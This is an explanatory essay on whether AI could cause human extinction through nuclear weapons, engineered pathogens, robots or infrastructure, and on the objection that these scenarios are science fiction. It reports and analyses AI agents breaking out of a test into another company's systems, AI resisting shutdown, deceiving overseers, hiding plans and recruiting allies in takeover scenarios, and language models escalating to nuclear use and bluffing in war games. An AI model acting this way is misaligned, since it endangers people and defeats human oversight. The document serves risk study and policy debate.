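# Weapons, pathogens, robots and infrastructure as routes to AI-caused extinction, and the science-fiction objection

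## The claim, the objection and the reply

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity is much older than the AI systems now in use. People who make it usually name a physical way everyone might die: a nuclear war, an engineered disease, armies of machines, or the failure of power, water and food systems. Critics answer that nobody has seen such a thing happen and that the scenarios belong to science fiction. Defenders reply that one should judge an unprecedented event by where measured trends lead. The argument occupied philosophers and a few computer scientists for decades, and by September 2026 the president of the United States was taking part in it.

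### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's power to shape its future. A global catastrophe kills or ruins very many people worldwide but leaves survivors who can recover. An engineered virus that killed half the people on Earth would be far worse than anything in recorded history, but it would be a global catastrophe, because about four billion people would remain, with fields, libraries and the knowledge of how to rebuild. If the virus killed everyone, it would be extinction. Talk of AI "doomsday" often confuses the two. Joanna Bryson, an AI expert at the Hertie School in Berlin, distinguished them in TRT World's *Contemplating the impact*. She said that using AI to spread a poison such as anthrax more quickly would be a "horrible, awful weapon" but "not an existential threat".

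The second half of the definition of existential risk covers outcomes in which nobody has to die. The Wall Street Journal reporter Sam Schechner describes one in the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, in which people gradually hand over control to machines until they can no longer decide, or even understand, where they are heading. Some researchers call this enfeeblement. Others have speculated that AI systems might keep humans roughly as humans keep pets. It is debatable whether such a world is as bad as one without humans, but it counts as existential if nobody could ever undo it.

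AI could bring about any of this in two ways. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in a way people cannot stop or reverse. The weapon may be the same in both. For example, a group that wants to kill could misuse an AI system by having it help design a pandemic virus. In a loss-of-control scenario that Schechner reports, the system itself secretly spreads a bioweapon and later triggers it with a chemical spray, because people stand between it and some goal. Researchers call the fault behind this second case misalignment, which means that the system, even without malice, pursues its goals in ways that ignore or conflict with human well-being.

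Small and imperfect examples of both misuse and loss of control appeared in 2026. In September Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had blocked a request for help with research to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company granted that such work can also lead to better vaccines, according to *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, so this is a doubtful case of misuse. In July a swarm of AI agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own, broke out of a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. OpenAI could still contain them, so the episode fell well short of full loss of control. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) also mentions observers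 who pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

A route is a chain of steps by which AI would lead to catastrophe through one physical means. Four come up again and again:

- Nuclear weapons: an AI system, or people using one, brings nuclear-armed states to fire on each other.
- Engineered pathogens: someone uses AI to design a disease worse than any natural one and releases it in many places, or an AI system arranges this itself.
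- Robot armies and autonomous weapons: AI systems come to command enough armed machines, including weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision, to overpower people by force.
- Infrastructure: AI systems seize or disable electricity grids, water supplies, transport and communications, and people die for want of what these deliver.

RAND, an American research institute, examined the first two in a 2025 study.

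### How the claim reached the public

Veiga traces the worry to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good described how this could happen. A machine smarter than any person could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Much of the present fear is based on this idea, now called recursive self-improvement.

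The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known book-length form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as a system that far exceeds human thinking in virtually every field. His most famous example, first published in 2003, concerns paper clips, and *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, sets out its steps. Someone tells a superintelligent system to produce paper clips, and it takes resources away from every other activity to make more of them. People try to stop it. Stopping it would mean fewer paper clips, so the system now has a reason to protect itself and to treat people as a threat. Because it is much cleverer than they are, it probably wins. The self-protection and the killing both follow from a harmless-sounding goal, without anyone giving the machine a wish to survive or a hatred of people.

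Many readers dismissed this as science fiction. Others took it seriously, including the physicist Stephen Hawking. In 2014, he and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned that AI systems might develop "weapons we cannot even understand".

ChatGPT then brought a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, issued a one-sentence statement that the world should treat reducing the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it does pandemics and nuclear war. Veiga counts more than 350 signatories, including the heads of the two leading companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The signatories did not say how AI would cause extinction. They cited pandemics and nuclear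 war to show how serious the risk is, not as means AI would use, though both are also possible routes.

At the 2025 Paris summit on AI, policymakers then turned away from existential risk. Brookings approved, partly because it thought AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, which is much less true now. But that same year the AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published another scenario, "AI 2027", in which superintelligent systems first marginalise people and then, by the mid-2030s, exterminate them as an inconvenience.

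The dispute began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced in a post that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the post drew more than 125 million views.

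Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. In a post reproduced in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. (Veiga attributes a 10% estimate to Coxon.) Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and other estimates do not measure the same thing. Amodei's 25%, from 2025, was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Veiga reports no consensus on the likelihood of any scenario, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as "unusually ambiguous".

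The argument became political within a week. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six months to a year. Klare (2026) reports in *How AI Could Kill Us All* that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to "hit the brakes", while President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". Some listeners suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch, since both companies were preparing to list their shares. Coxon replied that he had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his equity vested.

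Both men confined their warning to future systems. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Coxon as telling CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He thought the worst that current models could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. Hubinger also called the risk from current models "low", according to the same article. He worries about a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement.

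### AI systems in late 2026

Unlike the chatbots of 2023, current models carry out tasks for companies and private users as well as answering questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) lists market research, comparing insurance plans, negotiating contracts with suppliers and making sales calls, all with some errors. It also reports that AI has solved mathematical problems that had stood for decades and helped scientists to design new viruses. The models also change quickly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days of November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI claims, in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), that its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, beats September's GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of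 multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's safety ratings are perhaps more telling than this claim about its own product, since a company has little to gain from calling its product dangerous (unless such warnings are sales pitches, as some suspect). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rates the model Critical, its top level, for cybersecurity, and High for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. No earlier OpenAI release had reached High in self-improvement. However, the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but then has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

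### The objection and the reply in brief

People who warn of extinction from AI have trouble explaining how we would get from a model that negotiates contracts to the death of everyone. The Associated Press reported Coxon's admission that he needed to "work on" explaining exactly how AI would end humanity. He added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

In its simplest form, the critics' objection is that no AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, let alone an extinction, so every account of how one might do so is imagined. Adding detail to such an account makes it more vivid but no better supported, they argue, and it resembles films and novels because it is produced by the same method. They conclude that a sensible person should give these scenarios little weight until there is something to observe. One critic in the same Associated Press story called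 the arguments "sci-fi".

Defenders grant that there is no precedent, but reply that this settles very little, since an extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it. They propose to look instead at measures of AI ability, such as the length of the tasks that a system can complete. Such measures have risen for years. If they keep rising, systems will eventually be able to do what the scenarios require, so on this view the trend is the evidence of danger and the scenarios only illustrate it. Coxon adds that some of the fiction has already come true. Models that recognise when someone is testing them once seemed like science fiction, he says, and are now a routine part of the work. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI notes more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

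Brookings retells a comparison that illustrates the intuition behind the reply. Someone starts filling an empty Lake Michigan with a trickle of water and doubles the amount every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing to see, and an observer could truthfully say that no lake had ever appeared there, but 25 years later the lake is full. Brookings considers the comparison misleading because exponential growth in a finite system cannot go on forever, and nobody can guarantee that AI's growth will continue even into the near future.

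## What an AI would need in order to end humanity

Viruses, warheads, robots and failed power grids have little in common, but anyone who argues that AI could end humanity through one of them has to defend the same chain of premises:

- A means exists that can kill or disempower everyone.
- An AI system, or the people who use it, gains access to that means.
- Something, whether a person or an AI system, aims at that result.
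- The defences fail.
- The process continues after society collapses, until nobody is left or nobody can recover.

An AI's attempt to end humanity would fail if any necessary step failed. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND, examines whether every step could succeed.

### RAND's search for a fatal scenario

Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team doubted that AI could cause extinction because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single good counterexample would refute this, but a global catastrophe or the collapse of society would not count as one. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone,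 leaving aside whether it would try.

The RAND team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Even if an AI somehow launched all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries hold, Vermeer expects some people to survive. He argues that people live too far apart for anyone to target them all, that fires in the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. But in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as threats that could lead to extinction within 75 years. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the commission thought both unlikely,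 and that it was considering a war whose smoke would block sunlight and cause famine. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how bad such a famine would be, and climate modellers disagree about that too.

Disease came closer to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a pathogen would have to infect everyone and kill about 99.99994% of them. But 800,000 survivors might be worse off than their number suggests. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred people left and most villages would have nobody.

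Even so, the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them in some other way. The team could not decide whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

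The nearest thing to a counterexample came from climate change. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people would move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can also make far more powerful greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would heat the Earth until nowhere was habitable. According to The Sociable, the team called this a "true extinction threat" and a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", but acknowledged that it was unclear what AI would contribute. The case is good evidence that a means of causing extinction exists, but much weaker evidence that AI would lead anyone to use it, since someone would have to run a chemical industry on that scale and hide its purpose from international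 monitors.

The team also considered combinations. A pathogen that killed fewer than 99% of people could still cause extinction if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors lived. Even if enough people survived to sustain a population, they would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. These possibilities make the three separate verdicts less reassuring, although an AI that used two weapons would need access to both.

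The team drew four requirements from these cases. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal. It would need control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it was doing until it succeeded. It would also have to keep running without human maintainers, because someone or something would still have to hunt down the last survivors. In one scenario, an AI uses drones to spray a virus over populations, and the team expected the infrastructure the AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died. Robots might one day do the maintainers' work. RAND has warned separately that a software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control.

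Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly build one that has all four, perhaps without meaning to.

He nevertheless rejects a shutdown of AI development. He argues in Scientific American that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about the benefits of AI. They care a great deal, and he does not think they should give up these benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe", even extinction. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research, which would also help against lesser and more certain harms. The three cases do not settle whether the benefits are worth the risk. They show how hard it would be to kill everyone, but they give no probability of it happening, and the team distrusted others' forecasts (often between 0 and 10% by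 2100). Someone who put the risk at 10% could accept everything RAND found about pathogens and warheads and still want to stop AI development.

### Aims and defences

RAND's team held that extinction is implausible unless somebody intends it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, disagrees. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he imagines AI systems that escape, don't care about people, and have a goal that more computers would help them achieve. He thinks they would by default rebuild the world into something humans cannot survive, even if nobody intended extinction, as in Bostrom's paper clip example.

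RAND and Soares may both be right, because they start from different situations. RAND asked what it would take to kill everyone in today's world, where hundreds of megatons of exotic gas would have to be made deliberately. Soares starts from a world where AI systems can already build factories and power plants on a planetary scale. In his account, an AI could cause extinction without aiming to, but it would need far more physical control than in RAND's scenarios.

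The claim that almost any goal would have this effect is also doubtful. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes systems that try to maximise something at all costs from systems that merely tend to bring it about. An AI could plan and forecast for Walmart, as a good manager does, without any tendency to take over the world to increase Walmart's profits. The time over which a goal matters also makes a difference, since someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game they are playing has no reason to stop and accumulate resources first. Grace does not rule out dangerous goals, or the possibility that someone could fill these gaps in the argument, but she thinks that how strongly a system must pursue a goal before it becomes dangerous is an empirical question. Without investigating it, she thinks, one cannot tell whether the pressures towards building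 goal-seeking systems will lead to disaster.

In cases of misuse, a person supplies the aim, so the AI doesn't need one of its own. But that person has to want everyone dead, presumably including themselves and everyone they love, and very few people do.

The simplest defence is to switch the AI off. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, report that companies can still shut down AI systems that go rogue, but that some experts worry future systems will resist. In July 2025 Somani, Friedman and colleagues, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, called for comprehensive emergency protocols in case human oversight fails to constrain such a system. In another RAND paper from that year, researchers considered three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse set off at high altitude, a shutdown of the global internet, and the use of more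 limited "tool AI" against the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), they found none of the three reliable. They thought that such measures might provoke nuclear retaliation, and that the internet is too widely distributed to switch off completely without economic devastation.

Most defences against weapons work well before an attack. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, points out in Scripps News that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons on the internet. Few people build them, he says, because laws and police control the supply chains. An AI trying to build such a weapon would need the same materials and face the same controls, unless it could deceive the people who enforce them.

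### Conquest without extermination

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that killing everyone is the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their future subjects. It gives the example of the German air raid on Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and was followed by the country's surrender. By this reasoning, an AI that could make a similar show of strength would gain control long before it could kill everyone. It might not need much force, since it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and hire them. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means it liked and take centuries to do so.

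The reply shows that RAND's results do not set a limit on existential risk. If an AI permanently ruled eight billion people, RAND's team would not count that as extinction, but humanity would have lost the power to shape its future. Conquest also makes some of the four requirements easier to meet. A victorious AI no longer has to hide, and the people it has conquered can keep the power stations running while it builds machines to take over their work.

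But Rotterdam shows how little killing a power has to do when it is already strong. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was in their country and could plainly destroy more of their cities. The Observatory still has to show how an AI would reach a similar position, by getting control of weapons, machines or enough obedient people. It also has to show that the control would last. The Germans held the Netherlands for five years, until armies from outside drove them out, so a permanent conquest by AI would have to leave no outside force that could do the same. For the result to be extinction rather than subjection, the AI must also have some reason to get rid of its subjects, or at least no reason to keep them alive.

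The RAND team said openly that they were concerned only with human extinction, and they never claimed to have covered conquest. The Observatory therefore objects to how much comfort people take from the study, and doesn't dispute its calculations about survivors.

### Moves nobody can list

The Observatory's more fundamental objection was that RAND examined three ways of killing everyone but gave no reason why an AI much cleverer than RAND's researchers would keep to those three.

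Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises the argument behind this complaint. Bostrom had said that a superintelligence could improve itself, hack software across the world, manipulate people, make money and invent weapons, and that it would come up with better plans than humans could imagine. If that is right, finding problems with every plan humans have imagined proves little. Someone playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. Soares reasons in this way when he tells Scripps News that he is not worried about an AI that takes our nuclear weapons, but about one that "can start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes".

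We are confident in the chess program because it has won a huge number of games, but no AI has ever competed against humanity. Both sides in chess also start with the same pieces, whereas an AI that started from almost nothing would have no factories, soldiers or laboratories, and intelligence may not make up for that. Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, because the temperature, order and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece brings the whole thing down.

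Karnofsky assumes AI systems that can do only what a human could do while working remotely from a computer, so his case does not depend on unimaginable plans. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that whoever built the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware. They could also recruit human allies, through deception or honest promises, to buy property where the copies would be safe from shutdown. From there they could develop weapons or infiltrate the computers that control other people's weapons. Karnofsky doubts that competition between companies' systems would protect us, since the systems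 might cooperate with one another.

Karnofsky's version is easier to argue with than Soares's because people can check what a copy costs to run, whether copies can work together unnoticed, and how much they can earn. Its weakest part is the assumption, which Karnofsky states openly, that the systems all want to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason". He leaves the reason for later essays.

Critics say that the stronger version cannot be tested at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, precisely so that they do not turn into religious arguments. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, lacks the evidence its title would lead one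 to expect. (They run an AI company, and have heard from their critics that their work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral.)

The complaint is fair when someone answers every obstacle by saying that a cleverer system would find a way around it, because no observation could count against that answer. But an untestable claim may still be true, and RAND's hypothesis has a related limitation. It covers only scenarios that people can describe, so a plan that nobody can describe could never refute it, and the team's failure to find a conclusive scenario is only weak evidence that no such plan exists.

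Some of Soares's beliefs can be tested. Researchers could give successive AI systems a little money, few permissions and a difficult task in the physical world, with people trying to stop them. If the more capable systems kept failing for lack of equipment and materials, that would be evidence against the idea that an intelligent system can succeed starting from almost nothing. If each generation got noticeably further with the same resources, that would be evidence for the idea, though it would not show that later systems could defeat humanity.

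### Requirements that share a cause

RAND's team put no probabilities on their four requirements. Assigning probabilities and multiplying them tends to give a reassuringly small result. For example, if each requirement has a 30% chance of being met (a number invented for illustration) and the four are independent, the chance that an AI meets all of them is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

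Now suppose that a single breakthrough would let an AI meet all four requirements, and that without it the AI would meet none. If the breakthrough has a 30% chance, each requirement still has a 30% chance of being met, but the chance of meeting all four is also 30%, about 37 times higher than before.

Partial links between the requirements also matter a lot. Suppose the breakthrough has a 25% chance of happening, and each requirement has a 90% chance of being met with it and a 10% chance without it. Each requirement still has a 30% chance overall, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. If nothing else connects the requirements, the chance that all four are met is 0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴, or about 16%.

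Karnofsky's essay gives a reason to expect such links. The same large population of skilled copies could break into physical systems, persuade people to help and build robots to replace human maintainers, so an AI that met one of those requirements would be more likely to meet the other two. Getting better at engineering does not obviously make an AI more inclined to kill people, so the objective is different. If an AI had a 30% chance of having all three abilities and otherwise had none, and a separate 30% chance of having the objective, the chance of it meeting all four requirements would be 9%.

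Links between the requirements can also lower the chance of meeting all four. An AI that takes over a large part of the chemical industry will find it harder to hide, and a failed first attempt would put people on their guard. The sound method is to estimate the chance of meeting the first requirement, then the chance of meeting the second if the first has been met, and so on, and to multiply the results. Nobody has good data for most of these estimates. However the requirements are linked, the chance of meeting all four cannot exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one, so showing that any one of them is nearly impossible would be enough to show that meeting all four is too.

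## Nuclear weapons

Nine states already own nuclear warheads, so an AI that set out to use them would not have to build any. It could start a nuclear exchange without controlling every arsenal, because a launch by one state could lead others to retaliate. It could cause the first launch itself or get a human leader to want one. Nuclear states guard against both, but this conflicts with their aim of being able to fire within minutes if attacked.

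### From warning to launch

The American procedure is the best known. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. The two work on different physical principles, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both. If both detect an attack, officers brief the president on it and the possible responses. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine off the coast could take much less, so the president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

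Only the US president can order a nuclear launch, and nobody who carries out the order has the job of judging whether it is right. The president proves who he is with a secret code, and officers turn his order into a short encrypted message to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos. The crews check the message against codes they keep locked up, and at least two people must act together to fire.

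The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed its leaders. Under certain conditions, it could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, according to Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian news report on work by political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz.

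Nuclear warning systems have given false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a mass Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and did not trust the new system, so he reported a false alarm before he could be sure it was one. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines.

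People caught the machines' errors both times, but the officers in 1979 could check a second source of data, while Petrov had little except his own judgement. In Petrov's place, another officer might have passed the warning on, though his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation. Neither incident shows that more capable software would make things worse, since a better program might have distinguished sunlight from a rocket engine.

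### AI in warning and decision systems

In the simplest version of this route, an AI system that screens sensor data reports an attack that isn't happening, and a leader believes it. The system could also correctly report a real attack but present the options so that massive retaliation looks like the only sensible one. Either could happen by mistake, or a misaligned system could do it on purpose.

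Even a very accurate system would give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it wrongly reports an attack on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years, and that real attacks come on one day in a million. It would then raise about ten false alarms for every true one. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train it on, so they would have to use simulations and missile tests. Nobody could be sure how it would perform in a real attack.

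The safeguards are a human who decides and a second sensor that can contradict the first. Both get weaker if one AI system merges the data before anyone sees them, because the satellite and the radar no longer check each other. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) lists other weaknesses, including shorter response times, hallucinated outputs and automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine tells them. An officer who has seen a system be right for ten years will find it harder to do as Petrov did and reject its warning.

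There is still a case for using AI in nuclear warning systems. US systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. It would be safer if a president learned two minutes earlier that an alarm was false. Whether AI helps probably depends on whether people use the time it saves to check the warning or plan on deciding faster.

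The US armed forces seem to be bringing AI into nuclear operations slowly. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), think the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although it is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that integration is under way without the safety frameworks to manage it, and it wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for ways they could fail. These views are compatible, because even slow integration can happen before safeguards are in place.

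A government might also deliberately remove humans from the launch decision to make its nuclear threats more convincing. Such threats are hard to believe when retaliation would destroy the country making them, but a leader who had handed the decision to a computer could no longer back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. Some participants read that humans controlled the threatened strike, and others that an automated system did. Fakti.bg reports that with the automated threat, the public were over 13% more likely to believe Russia would go through with it, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Many people's answers did not change. The experiment shows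 what a government might hope to gain from such a system, though not that any government plans one. A state could also get this benefit by bluffing, which would leave its rivals to guess whether a computer really controlled the strike.

### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

To study how current AI systems would behave if they had a say in such decisions, researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders.

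The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). Each of five language models played all eight nations in an invented world for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and the result also depended on how people set them up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rerun of the same game in which two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation.

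In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

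At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield, in 95% of the games, which is 20 of the 21. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching the level of strategic threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
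|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulates accidents by randomly escalating some moves turned it into all-out war. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them.

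Much of the behaviour behind these alarming figures may come from the design of the game. A side gained "territory" by acting more aggressively than its opponent and lost it by making any concession, and enough territory won the game outright. A model could therefore win by launching everything while the other side held back, but no real government could count on winning that way. In the instructions, Payne also told some players that they were the aggressor and that the opportunity might not come again. Nobody died, no advisers objected, and a model may well have recognised the exercise as a game, where the sensible aim is to win and where people also launch missiles that they would never launch in office.

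Payne answers part of this criticism by noting that every model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently under the same historical framing. The Cold War setting alone therefore cannot explain their choices. This is a good argument against the idea that all the models follow the same script, but it does not show that any of them would act the same way with real weapons. Payne also grants that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

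The result for GPT-5.2 seems more useful than the headline figure. The model was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them to both rivals, but it won 75% of games with one. Its typical peak of escalation also rose, from nuclear posturing to above the threshold for strategic nuclear threats. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because the same scenarios always had deadlines. Even so, someone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have called it safe. An army considering a language model as an adviser would have the same problem, since a real crisis would differ from all its tests.

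Research is widening beyond escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) also covers proliferation and arms control. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Comparing models with humans in the same game is more informative than counting nuclear strikes, because it removes some of the effect of the game's rules, though the human baseline shows only how experts play a game.

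### Deception and stolen access

An AI outside the chain of command could try to deceive the people in it, for example by sending a missile crew a forged launch order. Codes are a strong defence against this, because a crew should not act on an order without a valid code, even if it comes in a perfect imitation of the president's voice.

Launch codes don't help if an AI deceives the president into giving a genuine order. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear the "poisoning" of nuclear decision systems with false or corrupted data. Faked sensor readings would do this. Months of false intelligence about an enemy's plans might too, and would prepare a leader to believe an ambiguous warning. The defences are independent sources of information, direct lines to the other government and enough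 time to use them. A crisis weakens all of these, since each side already expects the worst and has a reason to doubt what the other tells it.

Payne's games are weak evidence that models are inclined to mislead opponents. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, and at higher levels it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. But bluffing was part of the game, and misleading another model in a game is much easier than misleading a government with satellites, spies and thousands of analysts.

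The route most familiar from films is hacking into the launch system. To launch a missile, an intruder would have to get into networks that militaries keep apart from the internet, obtain valid codes, and in many cases get human crews to carry out the order. By contrast, the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 attacked a company on the open internet and needed no human to carry out the attack. But isolated networks can still be breached, as when the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, probably on a memory stick that someone carried into the plant.

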